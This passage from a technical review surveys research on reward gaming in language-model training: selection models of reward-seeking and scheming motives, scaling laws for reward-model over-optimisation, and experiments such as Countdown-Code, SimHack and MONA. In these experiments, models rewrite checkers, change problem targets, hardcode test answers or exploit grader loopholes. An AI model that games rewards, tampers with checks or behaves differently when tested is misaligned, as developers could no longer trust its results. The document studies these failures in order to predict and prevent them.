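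The remedy uses audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. It lowers the probability of the errors that auditors find, but first removes any part of that change that would slow the growth in acceptance. Because acceptance grows at least as fast as before, any reduction in accepted errors is matched by at least as large an increase in correct answers. In the digit task, this raised correctness to 97.2% when auditors checked every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter. The guarantee is weaker than these figures suggest because it holds only if the audits cover every kind of accepted error the agent produces.

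### From behaviours to motives

The growth equations track what an agent does but not why. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that uses a coding agent as its example, extends the idea of selection to the motives behind the behaviour. The modeller draws a causal graph from the agent's actions through its reward to its influence in deployment. Influence here means how much a pattern of thought still shapes what the agent does once people use it. The modeller then places a candidate motive on the graph and asks whether an agent that pursued this motive would reinforce it.

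If the reward comes from tests plus a reward model, three kinds of agent earn the most reward possible. A reward-seeker aims at the reward itself, and the essay groups it with agents that aim at something close to reward, such as being selected. A schemer wants something it can get only after deployment, such as long-term power, and earns reward as a means to that. The third kind has a collection of narrow habits, such as hardcoding answers when a test is wrong and flattering the reward model elsewhere. An agent with the motive that developers intended earns slightly less than all of these whenever the reward is flawed, because it passes only correct tests and misses the reward for passing wrong ones.

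Selection can't distinguish between motives that earn the same reward, so the essay adds a prior over motives, much as in Bayesian reasoning. A single general motive may be simpler to represent than many narrow ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Narrow habits are faster to compute, which may favour them instead. Pretraining on human text may favour the intended motive. The essay also predicts that training won't fully maximise reward, since many current models apparently finish training without ever trying exploits that would have earned more.

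In Geodesic's toy model, an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thought produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Because their rewards are equal, the rich-get-richer equation applies, and whichever pattern the prior makes more common at the start takes over. The reward curves look the same in every run, and only a test outside the training tasks reveals which pattern took over.

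One omission the essay acknowledges is that developers test models and retrain those that fail, which selects against motives that training alone would favour. For example, they can offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, but a schemer might recognise the test and refuse. Another omission is that the result of training may depend heavily on the order of events. An agent punished early for a crude hack may never try the subtler version that would have worked. Commenters added that capable agents may reflect on their motives and revise them, and that agents may keep learning after deployment. One commenter also objected to the argument that schemers are likely because many different long-term goals lead to scheming. On this view, counting goals means little without some account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, and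 it applies to most of the essay's priors, which favour some motives over others without specifying how strongly.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Meinke's *Physics of RL* puts some of these quantities into equations. In each training environment, a share $p$ of rollouts reasons about what the grader will reward. These rollouts earn $S$ on average and the rest earn $L$, so the expected reward is

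$$pS+(1-p)L.$$

The post calls $S$ and $L$ conditional skills. The log-odds of reward-seeking rise when $S$ exceeds $L$ and fall when it doesn't. Each skill improves in proportion to how many rollouts use it, at a rate set by its own learnability. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant either by starting with higher skill and spreading before the other rollouts catch up, or by starting with equal skill and improving faster.

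The number of environments matters because some of what an agent learns in one carries over to the others. Suppose that reasoning about the grader in one environment makes the agent more likely to do it in the others, while local skills, such as knowing the quirks of one code library, don't transfer. Each added environment then makes reward-seeking develop faster in all of them, without speeding up the local skills that compete with it.

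In a simplified version of the model, reward-seeking has a selective advantage of 0.3 in every environment until time 100, when local skill catches up, and practice in one environment counts a tenth as much in each of the others. Under the softmax rule, reward-seeking that starts at 0.1% reaches one half by time 100 only if there are at least 160 environments. If it starts at 0.01%, it needs about 1,660. Starting ten times rarer therefore requires about ten times as many environments, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Physics of RL* finds a roughly straight line in its own, fuller model. But under the replicator rule, reward-seeking in the simplified model would reach one half in time from either start with just one environment, so the predicted effect of having more environments depends heavily on how rare behaviours grow.

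The post also simulates up to 10,000 different environments. Each is a point in an abstract space, and carry-over between two environments weakens with the distance between them. More variety still favoured reward-seeking, as long as it had an average advantage in skill and carried over no worse than local skills. Meinke rescaled the distances to keep the simulations manageable, so the number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over has no meaning outside the simulations.

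The model rests on several assumptions:

- Every rollout either seeks reward or doesn't, and one number describes the tendency in each environment.
- Carry-over from different environments simply adds up.
- Getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other.
- Both kinds of rollout can eventually reach a perfect score.
- Training covers all environments at once and continues until nothing changes.

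Meinke relaxed the last of these assumptions by introducing environments one after another, and reports similar results. The third assumption is probably the least realistic. An agent that reasons about its grader still has to write the code, so it should benefit from ordinary programming skill, and the post notes that this would make reward-seeking spread more easily.

A commenter's objection about network capacity is more serious. Skills take up capacity, but *Physics of RL* ignores this. If reasoning about reward works everywhere, a network could learn it once instead of learning separate skills for each environment, and reward-seeking might then become dominant however rare it was at first. If reasoning about reward instead relies on local skill in every environment, the network needs capacity for that skill anyway, and the extra reasoning may not help enough to justify the additional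 capacity. Accounting for capacity could therefore shift the prediction in either direction, but the model has no way to include it.

One commenter also objected that broad usefulness doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from other general skills. Arithmetic carries over between environments as well, so the same equations would predict that varied training favours such skills too. Another thought the post conflated whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. An agent might plan elaborate ways to satisfy a flawed reward function without ever considering changing that function, which this report would call gaming without tampering.

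### Reward as a goal

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner disputed an assumption behind many arguments about reward gaming, that a trained agent wants reward. In the usual kind of training, the agent acts, the training program computes a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that the rewarded actions become more likely. The network needn't receive the reward as an input or represent it at all. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the agent's habits of thought. An agent rewarded for picking up rubbish may come to pick up rubbish whenever it sees some, without having any goal that involves reward.

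The argument is correct about the mechanism, as the growth equations show. In $\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)$, reward determines which behaviours spread, and no term represents what the agent wants. Cheating can therefore become the dominant behaviour in this model even if the agent has no concept of a test score.

Turner's argument undermines predictions that treat the trained agent as an optimal reward-maximiser, so it counts against reading a causal influence diagram as a forecast of what a trained agent will try to do. The standard agent's behaviour in the diamond-collecting grid world is not a forecast either, because the designers defined that agent as maximising future reward. The diagrams are still useful to engineers, because training will reinforce an edit that the agent stumbles on, whatever its motives.

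Training also won't necessarily produce the motive that would earn the most reward. It changes the network in small steps from its current state, and there may be no series of improving steps that leads to the highest-scoring policy.

Definitions such as hackability are unaffected, because they compare policies regardless of why an agent follows them. The bounds based on correlation or error and the models of selection by score are also unaffected, because they describe what happens to the true reward when the proxy rises, whether or not the agent cares about either.

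Turner's argument offers only limited reassurance. Some systems do use reward directly, for example by planning with a learned prediction of it. And a language model that knows how developers train such models can reason about what the grader will reward, so training can sample and reinforce "do whatever will score well" like any other behaviour. The argument shows that this outcome isn't automatic, but not how often it occurs. *Physics of RL* takes the same starting point, noting that an agent could in principle reach a perfect score by memorising a good action for every situation. The results from the late o3 snapshot, described earlier, suggest that training can nevertheless produce agents that respond to what they think will be rewarded.

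## Fitting curves to observed over-optimisation

Researchers can also measure how the true reward changes as optimisation continues and fit a formula to the measurements, without assuming a mechanism. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this method in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to predict how far one can optimise against a reward model before the true reward starts to fall, a decline they call over-optimisation.

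### A large reward model in place of people

Fitting such a curve takes many measurements of small differences, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

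The researchers then optimised policies against the proxies, mostly using a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. They used best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, the latter usually without a KL penalty. At each stage they recorded the proxy's score and the judge's.

The judge needs to be much larger than the proxies for the experiment to be realistic. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. A company could train the coding agent on a small set of unit tests and use a much larger hidden set as the judge.

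### The two formulas

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy, and $R(d)$ the gain in true reward. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ come from the data, separately for each method. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of samples, provided no two outputs have the same score:

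$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With invented coefficients of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the formula for best-of-n gives these gains.

| Samples | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 or 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak is at $d=a/2b$, which is 2 here, and its height is $a^2/4b$, which is 1. (A caption in the paper gives the height as $a/2b$, but that is the peak's location.) The curve is flat near the top, so any number of samples between about 30 and 1,000 gives a gain within 5% of the best. A company that picks the best of $n$ submissions therefore doesn't need to know the peak precisely.

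For reinforcement learning, the formula peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, so the peak's location depends exponentially on $a/b$. With $a=1$, raising $b$ from 0.25 to 0.30 moves the peak from a divergence of 4 to 2.8 for best-of-n, but from about 403 to 106 for reinforcement learning. A small error in fitting $b$ can therefore greatly change when the company should stop.

The second formula can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope is infinite at zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which makes the slope at zero finite, but the modified formula predicted later measurements substantially worse.

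### What the curves predicted

For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every size, and $b$ fell as the proxy grew. A smaller $b$ moves the peak further out and raises it. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from 0.30 to 0.25 raises the peak gain from 3.1 to 5.0. Researchers can use these trends to estimate the peak for a proxy of a size they haven't trained.

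The best evidence for the first formula is a prediction made in advance. The researchers chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. The extrapolation was short, though, because $d$ grew only from about 2.4 to 3.2. They chose the second formula after seeing all the curves for different proxy sizes and amounts of data, so fitting it to the early part of each curve and checking it against the later part is a weaker test.

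Other patterns were harder to describe:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat guessing. More data helped after that, but the coefficients didn't follow a clean trend.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, yet peaked at almost the same divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.
- No formula fitted the proxy's own score well, although that is the score a company can see during training.

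The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the judge scored below average. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the judge scored higher than the sponge.

### Training directly on preferences

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best known, trains the language model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, measuring both against the reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. Their stand-in for the true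 reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

The true reward still rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The results therefore support using the square root of the divergence, but don't show which of the two formulas is right. Neither formula can hold at every distance, because a win rate must stay between 0 and 100%.

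### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers often collect new comparisons on the trained policy's outputs, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with unchanged coefficients, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Bigl(a-b\log\frac dk\Bigr)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

The extra rounds add $b\,d\log k$ to the gain. At the peak in the invented example, where $d$ is about 20, four rounds would raise the gain from 5 to 12. The formula also implies that the benefit grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, which the researchers didn't expect to hold.

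In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter judge. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, mostly over the first three, and a little remained after the fourth.

Both assumptions behind the prediction look doubtful in this experiment. The reward model became more reliable with each round, so the coefficients probably changed. The distances also didn't accumulate across rounds, because the most reliable approach restarted the policy from its original state each time and trained the new reward model on all the comparisons so far. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it couldn't recover from over-optimisation in earlier rounds.

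New data doesn't always help this much. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on the gaming behaviours found during training didn't prevent gaming. The retrained model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.6%, up from 78.5%.

### Choosing among samples after training

For best-of-n, researchers can calculate the curve without choosing a formula for it. Rank the reference policy's outputs by proxy score, and let $r(u)$ be the average true reward at percentile $u$, written as a number from 0 to 1. The expected true reward of the best of $n$ is then

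$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this case and some related ways of selecting outputs. They state that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stricter, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

They claim this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose submissions are worth 0 in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking, 1 from there to the 95th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 in the top 0.1%. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward rises to 0.76 with four samples, falls to 0.09 with about 80, then climbs towards 1. The result does hold for best-of-n if $r(u)$ has at most one turning point.

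When there is a single peak, the best $n$ solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

Khalaf and colleagues solve this numerically, using true-reward scores for a sample of outputs. They tested the method with proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and a larger reward model as the judge. Where over-optimisation occurred, they could find a sample count that avoided it. A company using this method for the coding agent would need experts to review some of the agent's submissions, including enough of the highest-scoring ones to show what happens at the top of the ranking.

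Some experiments find no fall. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports none with up to 256 samples, and so looks for one in reinforcement learning instead. This result is consistent with the 2022 formula. In the invented example, the gain at 256 samples is still within half a percent of its peak, and few experiments could detect a drop that small.

### Fits published in 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. The peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, a term that grows by only 40% from the smallest dataset to the largest, which is 500 times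 bigger.

Their explanation treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain over the reference policy can then be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. The first limit is the one that normally distributed scores gave earlier, and it accounts for the initial rise with $d$. The second holds because $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Once $K$ exceeds the second limit, moving further from the reference policy brings no more guaranteed benefit. The bound levels off there, so it doesn't explain why the true reward falls.

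With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but $\log M$ did slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. The experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt, so datasets with more comparisons always had more prompts too, and the fit can't show which of the two mattered.

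Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that write their verdicts as text, using a creative writing task and a judge with 32 billion parameters. They summarised the results by how much policies improved as models grew, measured in Elo points, a rating based on pairwise contests. For reward models that gave only a verdict, doubling their size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it uses six coefficients for 16 configurations, and the researchers call it a description of their data, not a prediction. They also declined to draw a safe limit on KL divergence from their results, because earlier processing had smoothed some of the measurements.

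They also found that choosing the more accurate reward model can lead to a worse policy. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on test data hold up equally well under optimisation. In the 2026 experiments, reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but those that gave only a verdict produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

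### Blind spots that the judge shares with the proxy

If the judge and the proxy make the same mistake, the curve can keep rising while the policy exploits that mistake. Suppose the hidden tests and the training tests both leave out empty inputs. An agent whose code crashes on empty inputs loses no points on either, and the company training it will think it can safely optimise further than it can. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be strongly correlated, and that their experiment leaves out any gap between the judge's labels and what people want.

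There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrate less accurate models, especially ones from their own family, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises work on more than 350 models, which found that using different companies' models doesn't guarantee independent errors.

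The judge and proxies in the creative-writing study all came from the Qwen3 family. When Raychev and colleagues had another Qwen3 model compare the best outputs, it chose those from policies trained with verdict-only reward models in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the original judge's ranking.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using several judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if three models from different companies all agree that it is, and checks each model against human graders. The paper still calls the panel a stronger reference rather than the truth. For the coding agent, experts could review samples from several points along the curve, including some beyond the apparent peak. If they rate those later samples as no worse than those at the peak, the fall may come from the judge's errors.

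### Problems with KL divergence

KL divergence gives tidy curves for a single method but is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to damage it. A policy can increase divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true one, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect on reward. An engineer therefore can't find the divergence at which the true reward peaks under best-of-n and use it as the limit for reinforcement learning.

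When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the proxy's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence without measurably improving the true reward. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

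### Why the true reward falls

A good fit doesn't show why the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the $b$ term mainly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar outputs, but their experiment doesn't test this. The true reward can also rise and then fall because the proxy omits some qualities, or because its errors vary more for bad outputs than for good ones. These causes need different remedies. If the proxy omits readability, for example, collecting more comparisons from a judge that ignores readability won't help.

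Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Unit tests are another exception. Picking at random among the submissions that pass keeps the reference policy's ratio of working solutions to cheats, as does the optimum under a KL penalty. If that ratio is 600 to 1, the chance of getting a working solution rises with more samples and levels off at 99.8%. Reinforcement learning on the same tests can still make the agent cheat nearly every time, and the company could not predict this from a curve measured with best-of-n.

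## Testing a model in small training setups

Before relying on a formal model of how reinforcement learning treats a shortcut, a company should test it in a small training setup, where experiments cost little. The setup is suitable if researchers can compute the true reward exactly, the agent has a shortcut to the proxy reward, and the researchers can set or measure the quantities in the model's equations.

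For example, researchers could use even a very small language model to test which of the two growth rules is more accurate. Suppose one agent recognises the tests in 5% of its attempts before training and another in 0.1%. If the first takes 50 steps to reach 50%, the second should take about 2,000 steps under the softmax rule or about 115 under the replicator rule.

### The procedure in order

The researchers first write down both rewards and define what counts as gaming. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems whose prompts mention a function called run_tests() without showing it. A model can write its own version, and it earns full reward if its code passes either the real tests or the ones it wrote. Deng and colleagues also count a rollout as gaming if the code is correct but the model's own tests would accept a trivial placeholder. A definition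 based only on the two rewards would not count that rollout as gaming, so the choice of definition affects every later measurement.

The next step is to measure how common the shortcut is before training. If it appears in only 0.1% of rollouts, researchers need about 100,000 rollouts to see it 100 times, which gives a standard error of a tenth of the estimate. If 4,000 rollouts contain no cases, the frequency could still be as high as 0.075%. Deng and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 rollouts for each problem. Researchers testing *Physics of RL* would also measure skill gaps and carry-over at this stage.

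Researchers then write down the formal model's prediction and vary one factor while holding the rest fixed. Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate, the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the size of the trained model. Even from the same starting policy, these choices greatly changed how soon half of all rollouts showed reward gaming. With more rollouts per problem, training reached that point earlier, probably because the rare shortcut turned up sooner.

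Finally, they repeat each run with several random seeds. Deng and colleagues ran eight training recipes ten times each, then used five runs of each recipe to predict the median onset in the other five. The average error was 24%, so even five runs give only a rough estimate of the median onset.

Their simulator did better. It tracks the probabilities of correct, gaming and other rollouts for each problem, and learns from earlier runs how each batch changes them. After fitting it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they predicted the median onset for a model with 4 billion to within 11% on average. Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one recipe, presumably because no run reached the halfway mark. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 13% and the other method's is 27%. They also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems, which in real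 training delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings.

### Nine proxies and sudden shifts

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of this kind. They used simulators of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, plus the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies. For each environment they chose a true reward and wrote proxies that weighted its parts wrongly, measured a related quantity instead, or covered too small an area. They then trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy.

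| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward falls in larger networks | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
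| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Besides network size, the researchers varied three other measures of capability, which were the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward, although the table lists that flaw as harmless when only network size varies. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy roughly unchanged. So testing a proxy against only one measure of capability may miss failures that appear when another is varied.

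The sudden shifts are harder to predict. In the traffic simulator, small networks learned to merge onto the highway by slightly slowing the other cars. Above a certain size, networks learned to block the on-ramp instead, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic experiment. The small networks provided no data on this behaviour, so fitting a curve to their results more closely would not have helped predict it. Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have given much warning either, because it was positive in most of the cases where gaming occurred.

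Deng and colleagues predicted a larger model's behaviour from a smaller one's, but they had sampled the larger model's behaviour before training, and both had access to the same known shortcut. Pan and colleagues' larger networks found a strategy that the smaller ones didn't use. To predict this, a modeller would have to include the strategy in advance and specify how its starting frequency or skill depends on network size.

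Pan and colleagues suggested comparing each new policy's actions with a trusted policy's and flagging large differences. Every detector they tried did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with both an exact true reward and a shortcut. Mathematics problems with known answers usually lack the shortcut, and realistic coding environments have shortcuts but make the true reward hard to determine. In the *Countdown-Code* task, the model has to combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the numbers and target and another with the function that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both.

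The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checking function accepts the answer, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. A rollout counts as gaming if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. The model can only do this by rewriting the checker or changing the problem. In one case, a model couldn't make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

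Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, two learned to game the reward and the other six got better at the real task. The researchers then trained those six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They used only solutions that passed the checker, but 1.2% of these passed by tampering. After both stages of training, Qwen2.5-7B gamed the reward on 96% of problems, and Qwen3-8B did so on most of them. The smaller models gamed it much less often, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly at all. The abstract's claim that 1% contamination is enough to cause gaming is true of only some models.

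A control run provides the best evidence that the tampered examples caused this. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, gaming stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78.

To test whether the share of gaming examples matters, the researchers fixed the preliminary training set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them gaming examples. Gaming started latest at 5% in all three small models. Llama 3.2 3B ended up gaming about 80% of the time at every share, although it had stayed below 20% after preliminary training on the original dataset. That dataset contained about 190 gaming examples, and the 5% version contained only 100, so the share seems to matter more than the number.

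However, the dose test has no 0% condition, in which all 2,000 examples would be clean, so it cannot separate the effect of the honest examples from that of the gaming examples. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% gaming with the 5% dose but had reached about 60% with reinforcement learning alone, perhaps because the honest examples taught it to solve more problems. The paper also reports no repeats with different random seeds.

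The researchers tested whether the gaming carried over by giving the trained models ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests. On HumanEval, a standard set, the share of passing solutions that gamed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder problems from LeetCode, the shares after training were 14% and 10%. The models now hardcoded answers instead of rewriting the checker, which Khalifa and colleagues take as a sign that they had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. This is plausible, but the HumanEval prompts used the same two-file format as the training prompts and also said that only passing would earn a reward, so the carry-over to coding tasks that look different could be smaller.

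*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same environment with 10% gaming demonstrations and adds a run trained directly on the true reward. Every test of this kind should include such a run where possible. If that run also does badly, the task may be too hard for the model, and the proxy may not be the cause.

### Replacing an ideal component with a learned one

A small test often gives a method something that no real developer has. One example is Camera Dropbox, a grid world that Farquhar and colleagues used to test MONA. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both in. The proxy reward is 1 for each box, while the true reward is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Blocking the camera therefore raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 and lowers the true return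 from 1 to 0, ignoring a small penalty per step.

MONA relies on an overseer's estimates. In this test, Farquhar and colleagues computed them from the best policy under the true reward, so the overseer was perfect. Over ten trials, ordinary training led the agent to block the camera, while MONA led it to push in one box. MONA also corrected an agent that started out always gaming, so it worked even when the agent had already discovered the shortcut. When the researchers added random noise to the estimates, the agent did the intended task less reliably. With very noisy estimates, it also gamed more than it did with none.

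Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer with two learned classifiers that estimate how likely an action is to be intended behaviour and how likely it is to be gaming. The approval signal was the difference between the two estimates.

| Training | Gaming | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
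| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data that the original researchers released, not from new training runs. The original runs lasted about a million steps, while Heath's lasted at most 3,072 and mostly used a single seed. The learned overseer may have prevented gaming, or the agent may have been too poorly trained to learn either strategy. Heath acknowledges this and says longer training could lead to better performance or to gaming.

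Two more runs would help distinguish these explanations. One would use ordinary training for the same number of steps. If that also produced no gaming, the zero in the last row would not be evidence about the overseer. The other would start from the policy that always games and test whether the learned overseer corrects it. For now, the result shows only that MONA's success with a perfect overseer doesn't guarantee a useful agent with a learned one.

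### Planting a shortcut or waiting for one

Small models may use a shortcut so rarely that a test of manageable length never shows it becoming more common. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied mathematics problems graded by another language model. Such graders sometimes accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers searched 174,760 responses from their starting model for 14 kinds of non-answer and found only 19 non-answers in total. Three training runs that started from a model without planted shortcuts showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

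They therefore planted the shortcuts. They fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers after replacing some with the non-answers, each at a frequency of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. Across three versions of the starting model, each non-answer appeared once at each frequency, so its frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the grader. Before training, they calculated each one's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded uses per step:

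$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,\times\,\text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step (256), $\hat p$ is the measured frequency of the non-answer, and FPR is the rate at which the grader accepts it. If a non-answer appears 2% of the time and the grader accepts it half the time, its exposure is 2.56.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the non-answer with the highest exposure was the first to spread rapidly. The grader's error rate alone predicted the correct one in 6 runs, and frequency alone did so in 2. Deng and colleagues found that a policy with more gaming at the start can take longer to reach one half, but they compared different policies and recipes, whereas Lyu and colleagues compared shortcuts competing within one run.

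The time before a non-answer took off was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. This fits the softmax rule better than the replicator rule, under which the time depends only on the logarithm of the starting frequency. The evidence is weak because, in the runs with the four main graders, every non-answer that took off had been planted at 1.2% or 4%. Planting one at 0.1% and training for long enough would be a much stronger test.

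Planting has two drawbacks. It fixes the starting frequency of each shortcut, which a full model of emergence ought to predict. Lyu and colleagues can predict which shortcut will spread from a given starting mix, but not how often a new model will use each one. Planting can also determine what form the gaming takes. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B had been shown o4-mini's tampered solutions and nearly always rewrote the checker, while Qwen2.5-3B developed its own shortcut during reinforcement learning and always changed the target.

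The planted examples may also change the model in other ways. In the main runs, they made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues also tried planting only two non-answers, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. Exposure still identified which would take off first in all six runs, but the takeoff came after only 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps.

Waiting for shortcuts to emerge avoids these problems, but it takes a lot of resources, and a negative result is hard to interpret. A sensible compromise is to sample many models without planted shortcuts to learn which shortcuts they use and how often, then plant those shortcuts at several frequencies, including realistic ones, to test how they spread.

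### Signs of an uninformative test

- Every plausible model predicts the same result. If the only shortcut is obvious, common and always rewarded, almost any model will predict that it spreads. For their smaller experiment, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs in which exposure disagreed with either frequency or the grader's error rate, so at least one prediction had to fail.
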